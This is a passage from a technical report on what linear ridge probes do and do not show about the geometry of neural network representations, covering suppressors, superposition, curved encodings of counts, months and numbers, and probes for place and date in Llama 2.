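w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

R² = w·Cov(x, y) / Var(y)

For a finite set of tokens, XᵀX/n and Xᵀy/n replace Σ and Cov(x, y), which gives the ridge formula with λ = 0.

Cov(x, y) measures how each embedding coordinate varies with the value. Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ lowers the weight on directions in which other features cause a lot of variance, so the probe's weights depend on everything else in the embeddings as well as on the value.

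### Red and a second feature in two dimensions

Take embeddings with two coordinates,

x = z A + g B + noise

where z is red intensity and g is how common the colour's name is, both in standard units. Red shifts the embedding along A = (1, 0), and the second feature shifts it along B = (0.8, 0.6), which is 37 degrees away. The noise has a variance of 0.1 in each coordinate and stands for everything else.

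| Case | R² for red | Weights | Angle between weights and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at right angles to A, features independent | 0.91 | (0.91, 0) | 0° |
| B overlaps A, features independent | 0.81 | (0.81, −0.84) | 46° |
| B overlaps A, correlation 0.5 | 0.85 | (0.73, −0.59) | 39° |
| B overlaps A, correlation −0.5 | 0.79 | (0.83, −0.98) | 50° |
| Red absent (A = 0), correlation 0.5 | 0.23 | (0.36, 0.27) | none |

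In the second row, the first coordinate alone would give an R² of only 0.57, because it contains 0.8g as well as z. The second coordinate contains 0.6g and nothing about red, so the probe subtracts some of it to cancel g. Cancelling g completely would take weights in the ratio 1 to −1.33 and would amplify the noise, so the best weights cancel only part of it. Without noise, they would cancel it completely, and R² would be 1 despite the overlap.

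Statisticians call a variable like the second coordinate a suppressor, because it is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model that includes the patient's sex can correct for this difference and predict the disease better, even if the disease is equally common in men and women.

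A correlation between the features can raise or lower R². If redder colours tend to have more common names, both features shift the embedding in the same direction and the signal is stronger. If redder colours tend to have rarer names, the two shifts partly cancel.

The last row is the most worrying case for interpreting a probe. The embeddings have no red component, yet the probe scores 0.23 because it predicts red from the second feature, which is correlated with it. If the correlation were 0.9, the probe would score 0.74. One safeguard is to test on tokens for which the two features are uncorrelated. On such tokens, the score in the last row falls from 0.23 to −0.23, while the score in the third row falls only from 0.85 to 0.79. The full grid of 216 colours provides this safeguard for its own channels, since red, green and blue are uncorrelated across the grid.

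### Weights and the direction of the value

The probe's weights in the second row point 46 degrees away from A because they have to pick up red while avoiding the second feature.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they used linear classifiers to decode brain recordings and assumed that large weights marked the brain regions involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish the weights that extract a signal (the filter) from how strongly that signal appears in each measurement channel (the activation pattern). In this report, w is the filter and A is the pattern.

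In 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid, the signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. Logistic regression consistently put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. Patterns calculated from the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

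Haufe and colleagues calculate the pattern as Σw divided by the variance of the predictions. For ordinary regression, Σw is just Cov(x, y), so one can skip the probe and regress the embeddings on the value, which gives A if the rest of the embedding is uncorrelated with the value. (Their formula gives the same direction but a longer vector, by a factor of 1/R², because it measures the shift per unit of the prediction instead of the value.)

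With a ridge penalty, the two methods no longer agree exactly. If λ is half the number of tokens, the weights in the second row become (0.5, −0.25), which is only 27 degrees from A, and R² falls to 0.66. Multiplying these weights by Σ gives a direction 9 degrees from A, while the direct regression still gives A.

Regressing the embeddings on one feature cannot separate it from correlated features. With a correlation of 0.5, the regression gives A + 0.5B, or (1.4, 0.3), which is 12 degrees from A. Regressing on both features at once recovers A and B separately, but only if the researcher has thought to measure the second feature.

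Small samples also make the estimated direction less accurate. For the sixteen reds with perpendicular remainders and a 2% value share, it is about 60 degrees from the true direction, because the average over sixteen tokens still contains a lot of their identity remainders. Haufe and colleagues suggest checking how well the signal can be decoded before interpreting a pattern.

The same distinction also appears in work on neural networks. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's hidden states meant to represent a concept, and researchers usually take it from a linear classifier's weights. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) points out that unrelated information in the training data influences directions obtained this way. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead fits directions by predicting the hidden states from the concept labels, the same reversal as above.

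### Subspaces taken from probe weights

Researchers sometimes treat the subspace spanned by a probe's weights as the value subspace. This is fine for plotting the probe's predictions, but it can cause errors in other uses.

For example, a researcher might try to make a colour redder by adding w to its embedding. In the second row of the table, adding w raises red by 1.9 units but also lowers the second feature by 1.4, while adding A changes only red. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of a related problem in language models, where a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may include other factors that accompany the concept in those examples.

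A researcher might also try to erase red by removing each embedding's component along w. A new probe fitted to the remainder would still reach an R² of 0.32 for red. Removing the component along A instead brings the R² for red to zero and lowers the R² for the second feature only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78. A failed erasure may therefore mean that the researcher removed the wrong direction, so it does not show that the network stores red in several places.

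Comparing probe-weight subspaces between networks is also risky. Even if two networks' embeddings shift along the same direction as red changes, the best probe weights can differ when the networks' other features differ.

### Interference as a cost

A real embedding holds far more than two features. If the features outnumber the dimensions, a probe for one feature cannot cancel all the others. The formula for R² implies that the best linear R² values of uncorrelated features add up to at most the number of dimensions. Three uncorrelated features in a plane can therefore have an average R² of at most 0.67, and 10,000 in 1,000 dimensions can average at most 0.1.

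A network can sometimes get round this limit by reading the features nonlinearly. Elhage and colleagues showed how with small autoencoders. Each input is a list of features, and each feature is zero with some probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The encoder turns this list, f, into a shorter vector h = Wf, where the columns of W are the feature directions. The decoder computes

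f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a constant for each feature. Without the ReLU, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions and ignores the rest.

With the ReLU, the number of features the network stores depends on how often they are active. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

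Two features can use opposite directions because when one is active, it pushes the other's score below zero, which the ReLU sets to zero. Errors occur only when both are active. A negative bias b reduces the harm from small positive interference, since a feature's score must then exceed a threshold before the feature appears in the output.

Suppose two independent features share one dimension in opposite directions, and each is zero 80% of the time. The best linear readout has an R² of 0.5 for each feature, while a simple ReLU readout reaches 0.88. Someone reading a ridge probe's score of 0.5 could wrongly conclude that half the information was missing, when the next layer could recover most of it.

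In this account, the network keeps interference low or filters it out. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with sparse, independent features, but they also tested correlated ones. When there was room, the networks tended to store correlated features at right angles to each other. With less room, they put them side by side, and with even less, they merged each pair into a single direction for the two features' shared variation.

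### When interference helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this picture is incomplete for realistic data, because correlated features can help reconstruct one another. The paper defines a set of features as being in superposition if every feature overlaps with at least one other in the set and some decoder recovers each feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can do this, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear one can. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which adopts these definitions, notes that features at right angles are not in superposition even if every neuron responds to several of them.

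Because of the limit on R², linear superposition of many features requires them to be correlated. If features outnumber dimensions, they cannot all have a linear R² close to 1 when they are uncorrelated, but they can when they are correlated enough to vary in only a few directions.

The simplest case is two features that always have the same value, f, stored in one dimension. If each has a direction of length 0.71, its squared length is 0.5. When the network reconstructs the first feature, that feature contributes 0.5f and the second contributes another 0.5f through interference, which add up to f. Prieto and colleagues show that when the features in a linear autoencoder vary in no more directions than the vector has dimensions, interference supplies whatever part of each feature its own direction leaves out.

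Constructive interference also needs smaller weights than filtering interference with a ReLU. Filtering requires each feature to have a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features, whereas with constructive interference they add up to the number of dimensions. A penalty on the squared weights, such as weight decay, therefore favours constructive interference, especially when the vector has few dimensions.

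To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on lists of words from Wikipedia articles, a setting they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They used the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as prepositions. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training examples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for every word that occurs in them and a 0 for every other word. The autoencoder was the same as in the earlier toy models, so the features were still known exactly, but their correlations came from real text.

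Correlations between words helped an autoencoder reconstruct them. It reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with an R² above 0.5 on new text, but the R² was close to zero when each word was the only input. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. The ReLU and a negative constant kept "Beatles" out of the reconstructions of similar passages that did not mention it.

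A high R² for a feature can therefore come partly from its neighbours. This is the trained counterpart of the last row of the table, but here the word also has its own direction, which the neighbours supplement. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the general idea to Hinton and colleagues (1986), who saw overlap between related features as a source of automatic generalisation.

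### The circle of months

In the Wikipedia data, January occurs more often with December and February than with August. When Prieto and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the month words' occurrences, the months formed a circle in calendar order. The month directions in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions formed a similar circle, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they occur with. The autoencoder's task did not require calendar order, so the circle probably reflects which words occur together.

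A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two month directions were at right angles. This supports the claim of linear superposition, but it isn't evidence that the directions form a circle. The decoder could use every dimension of the vector, not just the two plotted, and it can separate overlapping directions whether or not they form a circle.

The size of the bottleneck, the short vector in the middle of the autoencoder, had a large effect on how features were arranged. In a separate experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle when the bottleneck had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. On the Wikipedia data, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions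 and weaker ones at 800, but strong weight decay brought the clear clusters back at 800.

Different words in one network can also be at different stages. As the bottleneck grew, the months became nearly perpendicular sooner than the Roman numerals, which occur less often. In a network with 800 dimensions, using an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition. Presumably most of the other 5,405 did not reach the threshold with either kind of decoder.

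Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed meaningful clusters. A network can place a word near related words by using directions they share, without storing enough information to determine whether that particular word was present. A sensible arrangement in a plot is therefore weak evidence that the network represents each item accurately.

### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Correlations between inputs cannot explain every ordered arrangement. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is the case, such as whether a token is the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. Ridge probes test for value-coding features, which are continuous quantities, such as an angle or a coordinate, that a linear readout recovers.

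To produce value-coding features on purpose, they trained a network to classify which of eight compass directions one city lay in from another, using pairs drawn from the 1,000 most populous US cities. Subtracting coordinates is an easy way to solve the task, and each pair occurred only once, so the network could not learn the map from co-occurrence. A linear probe fitted to some cities' embeddings predicted the coordinates of others with an average R² of 0.98.

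The researchers then checked whether the network used these directions. When they kept the value subspace and replaced the rest of each embedding with its average, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed the value subspace instead, it fell to 22.4%. A second network, trained to add numbers modulo 113, gave similar results for sines and cosines. These results are much stronger evidence than R² alone that the network computes with the values. But if the map's value subspace came from the probe weights, removing it may have left some position information behind, as in the erasure example.

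Fraser's colour cube seems more like the map than the months, because the mixing task itself rewards embeddings that are linear in the colour channels. Prieto and colleagues suggest testing whether an arrangement follows how features occur together in the data. This is harder to test in ordinary text, where nearby cities may also appear in the same passages, and their paper leaves such cases to future work.

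Scaling affects the two kinds of feature differently. Doubling a vector's "dog" component plausibly means a stronger or more certain "dog". For a value-coding feature, the length of the component is the value, so doubling it gives a different value. In the formula e_i = c + A v_i + r_i, if a token has a red value of 0.7, doubling its value component changes v_i from 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to a red value of 0.9. For a token with a red value of 0.8, doubling gives 1.1, which no token has. Prieto and colleagues use the example of a cosine, where scaling gives a different cosine, possibly one outside the range from −1 to 1.

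Setting the red component to zero does not remove the concept either. It gives the average red value, whereas a zero "dog" component means no dog is present. Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest that value-coding features may be an exception to the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which scaling a feature makes it more intense. Longitude is a clearer exception than red, because a larger longitude is only a different place, while more red is also more intense red.

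Prieto and colleagues propose that a language model's representation of a city may have one component for its coordinates and another for the city itself. This resembles the division of an embedding into a value component and an identity remainder.

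## What R² does not show about shape

A ridge probe can score close to 1 on embeddings that lie along a curve. The six reds on a quarter circle, with an R² of about 0.999, were a mild case. A probe can also score well on longer arcs, which bend more, and recent studies have found strongly curved representations in language models. As before, numbers without a named source are calculated, not measured.

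### Half circles and full circles

Suppose a value runs evenly along an arc of a circle with radius 1. A token at angle t has the embedding (cos t, sin t), the angles run from −a to a, and t stands for the value. Because the arc is symmetric, cos t has no correlation with t, so the best linear readout uses only sin t. Its R² is a squared correlation:

R² = Cov(t, sin t)² / (Var(t) Var(sin t))

The covariance is the average of t sin t over the arc, which is (sin a)/a − cos a. For a half circle, a is π/2, the covariance is 2/π, and the two variances are π²/12 and 1/2. This gives

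R² = (4/π²) / (π²/24) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

For a full circle cut at one point, a is π, the covariance is 1, and the variances are π²/3 and 1/2:

R² = 1 / (π²/6) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

A plot of predictions against true values shows the bending better than R² does. With the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the half-circle probe predicts 0.79 for a value of 0.75 but only 0.91 for a value of 1, so the points form a slight S. On the full circle, the predictions rise and fall again, so values of 0.6 and 0.9 both get a prediction of 0.69.

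Leaving out a range is a harsher test. A probe fitted to the lower half of the half circle has an R² of 0.999 there and −1.9 on the upper half, where it predicts 0.49 for a value of 1. (A code with no order at all also fails this test, so a failure shows only that the code isn't straight.)

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is a list of tokens of different lengths. The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

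A linear probe on the hidden states after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. By coincidence, a noiseless half circle gets almost exactly the same score. To find the actual shape, the researchers averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of the averages. It took six components to capture 95% of the variance, whereas a straight line would need only one. In the first three components, the averages traced a twisting curve that looked like a helix.

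They also trained a classifier with separate weights for each of the 150 counts, and its typical error was 5 characters. If all counts were equally common, the linear probe's R² of 0.985 would correspond to an error of about 5.3 characters, so the probe was roughly as accurate as the classifier. Its accuracy did not show the curve.

One reason to represent a value along a curve instead of a straight line is to keep nearby values farther apart. A network has to distinguish a count of 41 from a count of 42 despite noise, and it cannot make its vectors arbitrarily long. The table compares four ways to place 150 counts with vectors no longer than 1. In the last row, the full range of counts covers half a turn on one circle, one and a half turns on a second and two and a half on a third, all with the same radius.

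| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts | Linear R² | Value share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 | 1 | 100% |
| Half circle | 2 | 0.021 | 0.986 | 83% |
| Full circle, cut at one point | 2 | 0.042 | 0.61 | 30% |
| Three circles | 6 | 0.072 | 0.999 | 20% |

The three-circle code keeps neighbouring counts more than five times as far apart as the straight line does. It is also the most curved, yet its R² is higher than the half circle's because the probe can use the extra waves to straighten the S-shaped curve in its predictions.

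This code also has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two values move apart, the dot product of their vectors falls from 1 to 0 at a sixth of the range, reaches −0.24 at about a quarter, and then rises to 0.17 before falling again. Similarities between the averages in Claude also went from positive to negative and back to positive. Making each count similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all others would take many dimensions, and fitting that arrangement into a few produces ripples. In a simulation, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its nearest neighbours and repelled by the rest, also settled into a rippled curve.

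The other reason is that a curve makes more functions of the value linearly readable. Along a straight line, every linear readout rises or falls steadily, so none can peak at a chosen count. On the half circle, the linear readout cos t peaks in the middle. Claude needs such a peak to detect that a line is nearly full. An attention head compares two vectors by taking a dot product after a linear transformation. If the count and the line width were single numbers, this would multiply them, and the product would have no peak where they match. When both are represented as curves, the head can rotate one curve to align each count with a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do this with different offsets.

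They also intervened on the subspace. Removing it substantially affected the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, they replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for another count. Making this replacement only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This shows that the model uses the subspace. The evidence that it uses the curvature comes mainly from the rotating heads. They had first tried one-dimensional regression probes, which they say worked poorly.

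### How language statistics produce curves

Curves can also arise without any task that rewards them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. They assume that for words on a common scale, such as months, this frequency (relative to chance) depends only on how far apart the two words are on the scale. January and March would then occur near each other as often, relative to chance, as April and June.

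In a table of these relations for the months, each row is a shifted copy of the one above. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. Word embeddings approximately store the leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so every principal component is a wave. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance, a wave of frequency k has an amplitude proportional to

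√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls. The slowest waves are the largest and form a circle, and the faster ones add ripples. Years do not wrap around, so their waves have slightly different frequencies and the curve stays open. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of a large language model. The circle of months in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders fits the same account.

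A linear probe on such a code approximates a straight ramp with a sum of waves, which is a Fourier series. On a closed loop, the circle that goes round n times contributes 6/(π²n²) to R². The first circle alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first two give 0.76, the first five give 0.89 and the first ten give 0.94. Karkada and colleagues prove that for a one-dimensional value the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of principal components, and they confirm this rate on Wikipedia embeddings. A rippled curve would therefore produce a high R² for years.

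The curves are surprisingly robust. The researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months, then trained 1,000-dimensional embeddings on a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months (excluding the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order, because other words that depend on the season, such as "ski" and "beach", supply the missing information. The theory covers only word embeddings, whereas a language model's hidden states also depend on context. The theory also implies that finding a circle is weak evidence that a model computes with it.

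### Helices and digits

Numbers are the best-studied case. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled the hidden state for a number *a* as a weighted sum of *a* and sines and cosines of *a* with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which they call a generalised helix. They reduced the hidden states to 100 principal components and fitted the weights by linear regression for the numbers 0 to 99.

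On an ideal helix, a ridge probe for a has an R² of 1, because a is one of the helix's terms. Without that linear term, the circles would give 0.62. But the linear term mattered little for addition. The researchers ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on one sum, replaced the hidden state for one of the numbers with a fitted state for a different number, and measured how much the score of the answer to the resulting sum rose. At the best layer, the rise was 8.34 with the real hidden state, 7.21 with the helix and 6.83 with the circles alone. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix gave 3.09. On three other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than the same number of principal components, so it doesn't capture everything the model stores about numbers.

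A high R² may not even require a representation of the whole number. According to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), Levy and Geva found that language models encode multi-digit numbers with a separate circle for each digit. For numbers from 0 to 99, one circle per digit gives a linear R² of 0.63. If each tens digit and each units digit had its own direction, in no particular order, R² would be 1, even for left-out numbers. The tens digits alone would give 0.99. Leaving out all the twenties would distinguish these separate digit directions from a representation of the whole number, as with the unordered colour levels. However, the *Weber's Law* study itself finds that the logarithm of the number explains 55–63% of the variation in distances between representations, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits.

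A linear probe can also fail to read a pattern that is visible in the embeddings. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periodic patterns in the number embeddings of every type of model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same data. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger pattern with period 10, but a linear probe for the last digit scored at chance on the LSTM and 85% on the transformer, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. In the LSTM, the periodic part lay along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also varied a lot.

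A model may not compute with a circle even when that circle is clear and readable. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents months and weekdays on circles at the input. To add to them, the model computes an ordinary sum using periodic number features in base 10 and 28 neurons shared between tasks, then converts the result back to a circle in later layers.

### Learning which functions are readable

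Measuring the value share is one way to look beyond the probe. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) call it reverse R² in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. In a simulation with two values and 1,024 features, ordinary probes scored close to 1 on both a random network and a trained one, but reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay. They point out that a value encoded faithfully along a curve also scores low. The three-circle code, for example, has a share of 20%. A low share alone therefore can't distinguish a curve from a large identity remainder.

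Modell's Manifold Probe addresses this by learning which functions of the value a linear readout can predict, and then using those functions to recover the shape. For items with values z_i and vectors x_i, it looks for a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σ (f(z_i) − w·x_i − b)² + λ_w|w|² + λ_f J(f)

The function f must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly. J(f) is the integral of the squared second derivative, which penalises wiggly functions. If we fix f as the value itself, we get a ridge probe. After finding the best function, we find the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

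Each f is a weighted sum of simple smooth curves called splines. Let K hold the centred values of these splines for every item, and let β hold their weights, so that f takes the values Kβ. For any β, the best w is the ridge solution, and its predictions are HKβ, where H is the hat matrix of the centred vectors. Substituting this into the objective leaves βᵀMβ, with

M = Kᵀ(I − H)K + λ_f S

where S expresses the penalty J in terms of the weights. Minimising this with the variance of f held at 1 gives the eigenvalue problem

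Mβ = ν (KᵀK/n) β

The smallest eigenvalue ν corresponds to the most predictable function. Without penalties, ν/n equals 1 minus the training R². On the noiseless half circle, sin t and cos t would both have an R² of 1, while t has an R² of 0.986.

The remaining step regresses the vectors on the learned functions. For each function f_k, this gives a direction

u_k = (1/n) Σ f_k(z_i)(x_i − x̄)

where x̄ is the mean vector, and the recovered curve is u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + … This works because the average vector for a given value is φ(z) plus the average of everything else. If the value and the remaining content are independent, the second part is the same for every value and drops out. Otherwise, the curve includes part of any correlated feature, as in the example with red and common names.

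Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States, all from an earlier study of space and time. Modell used half of each set for training and half for testing. The vectors were the hidden states at the last token of each name.

For release dates, the most predictable function was very close to the year itself at every layer, and its test R² closely tracked a direct ridge probe's. The year was therefore nearly the best single target, but probing for it alone missed the other readable functions. Modell rotated the top five functions at layer 16 to concentrate each on part of the range. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades, with test R² values from 0.34 to 0.44. For places, the best function had a higher test R² than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions distinguished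 individual states.

The method needs many more items than dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands for a large model. With only sixteen reds in 64 dimensions, a readout can fit any labels, so the learned functions would mean little without a strong penalty.

### Steering along the curve

To test whether Llama uses the curve for time, Modell fitted a three-dimensional version of it at each layer and prompted the model for the release dates of 1,400 works from the test set, 200 per decade. For each target year, he added 100 times the curve's vector for that year to the hidden state at the end of the title, then measured the probability that the model would answer with a year within two years of the target.

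The steering worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the work's decade. Its effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, presumably because the model had already copied the date to later tokens. Steering hardly changed the model's ability to answer with a year, except for targets in the 1950s.

The experiment shows that these directions influence the answer. It is weaker evidence about the exact shape, because adding 100 times a vector moves the hidden state far from the curve, and Modell doesn't compare the results with steering along a ridge probe's single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) stays closer to the curve by moving hidden states between the average vectors for neighbouring values. On tasks such as naming a colour from its hex code, the model's answers changed smoothly along this path. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026)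 concludes from a family of local probes that curvature "limits the validity of a single (global) linear direction".

### Decoding, shape, ownership and use

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a concept can be decoded, what shape it forms, whether that shape belongs to the concept or to a related one, and whether the model's output depends on it. The paper studies two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, using the hidden states at the equals sign. Each conclusion applies to one combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing.

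Of 1,620 combinations without preprocessing, 89% were decodable, meaning that the average hidden states for different values varied more than they did under shuffled labels. The researchers then compared how well named shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix, explained the data. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the winner was either a torus or a ribbon, their name for a helix whose radius changes with the value. This method can identify only shapes that the researchers included in the comparison.

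A shape found for one arithmetic concept may belong to a related concept. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may succeed by decoding the 21. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related concepts and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. By this test, only 19% of 1,330 shapes belonged to the concept under study.

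Removing the whole probe subspace lowered the models' accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and removing only the directions the shape occupied lowered it by 7.7. Shapes that belonged to the concept affected the output about as often (41%) as those inherited from another concept (42%). Only 46 of the 1,330 combinations passed all four tests.

That count depends on the chosen thresholds and on the lists of related concepts. The control in the test of use is also lenient, because it removes random subspaces of the same size as the shape's. A random five-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average about 0.1% of the variance, while the shape's directions come from a subspace chosen because the hidden states vary along it. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from removing more variance rather than from removing the shape itself.

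## What ridge probes find in large trained models

Fraser's colour-mixing transformer learned from equations that determine the value of every token exactly. A language model learns about Paris or red from ordinary text, so nobody knows in advance which values its vectors contain. Researchers have probed large models for places, dates, colours and joint angles. The probes often score highly, but researchers have disagreed about what the scores mean.

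### Places and dates in Llama 2

The best-known measurements are in Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They collected six sets of names and headlines with known locations or dates, ran each item through the Llama 2 language models, and saved the hidden state at its last token. These vectors have 4,096 coordinates in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. They trained ridge probes on the vectors to predict each item's latitude and longitude, or its date, and tested the probes on held-out items. For comparison, they also trained a nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 hidden neurons. The table gives the test R² at 60% of the models' depth.

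| Items | Number | Llama-2-7B, ridge | Llama-2-70B, ridge | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
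| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Adding a request for the location or date to the prompt barely changed R², but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it.

The nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that the values are linearly decodable. The second claim is safer, because a linear probe already scores 0.986 on a noiseless half circle, which leaves a nonlinear probe almost nothing to gain. The nonlinear probe also did worse on some datasets, scoring 0.467 against the linear probe's 0.564 on headlines with the 7B model. It probably overfit, so its score is a poor measure of how much nonlinear information the vectors held.

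Gurnee and Tegmark raised a more serious problem themselves. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country and no other geography. A probe can give each country's direction the average latitude of that country, and it will then place every town near the middle of the right country. The resulting map comes from the probe's training labels. (This is the code with one unordered direction per level of red, with countries in place of levels.)

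To test for this, they left out one whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. They scored the predictions by proximity error. An item's proximity error is the fraction of items whose predictions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions score 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out the country raised the error for places worldwide from 0.071 to 0.164, and leaving out the borough raised it for New York from 0.262 to 0.433. For historical figures, leaving out the century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119.

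The probe tended to put a country left out of its training data in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. A hierarchy of regions could produce this pattern, though unrelated country directions could not, because a probe trained without France can still use whatever France shares with the rest of Europe. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore call the result weak evidence that the probes extract features the model learned.

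They also fitted probes to only the largest principal components of the hidden states. As they added components, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose much faster than R². They read this gap as a sign that the models have their own coordinates, which the probe must convert into latitude and longitude. Part of the gap is arithmetic, though, because even a perfectly calibrated probe with a correlation of 0.8 has an R² of only 0.64.

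### The same decoder on word statistics

Barenholtz asked how much of this result requires a language model. The comparison uses the same places and historical figures, the same split and the same kind of ridge probe, but replaces the hidden states with static word vectors, which are derived from word co-occurrence and don't change with context. Each name's vector is the average of the vectors for its words.

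These averages reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. In the same study, Llama-2-7B scored 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, close to the published values. Word averages therefore reached between half and three quarters of the original R².

An average over words is the same for Paris in France and Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also tried vectors that each stand for a single Wikipedia article. These are learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles linked with it. The next table covers the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have such a vector.

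| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word average (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors' R² is 88% of Llama's for places and 98% for year of death. Their R² for places also matches that of the language model Pythia-2.8B, although Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a minority of predictions that miss by thousands of kilometres can offset a smaller typical error.

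Some of the word statistics behind these scores are easy to interpret. The vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for names of western places are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue". Each of these words is only a weak clue to longitude, but a regression can combine many of them.

### A map or a list of countries

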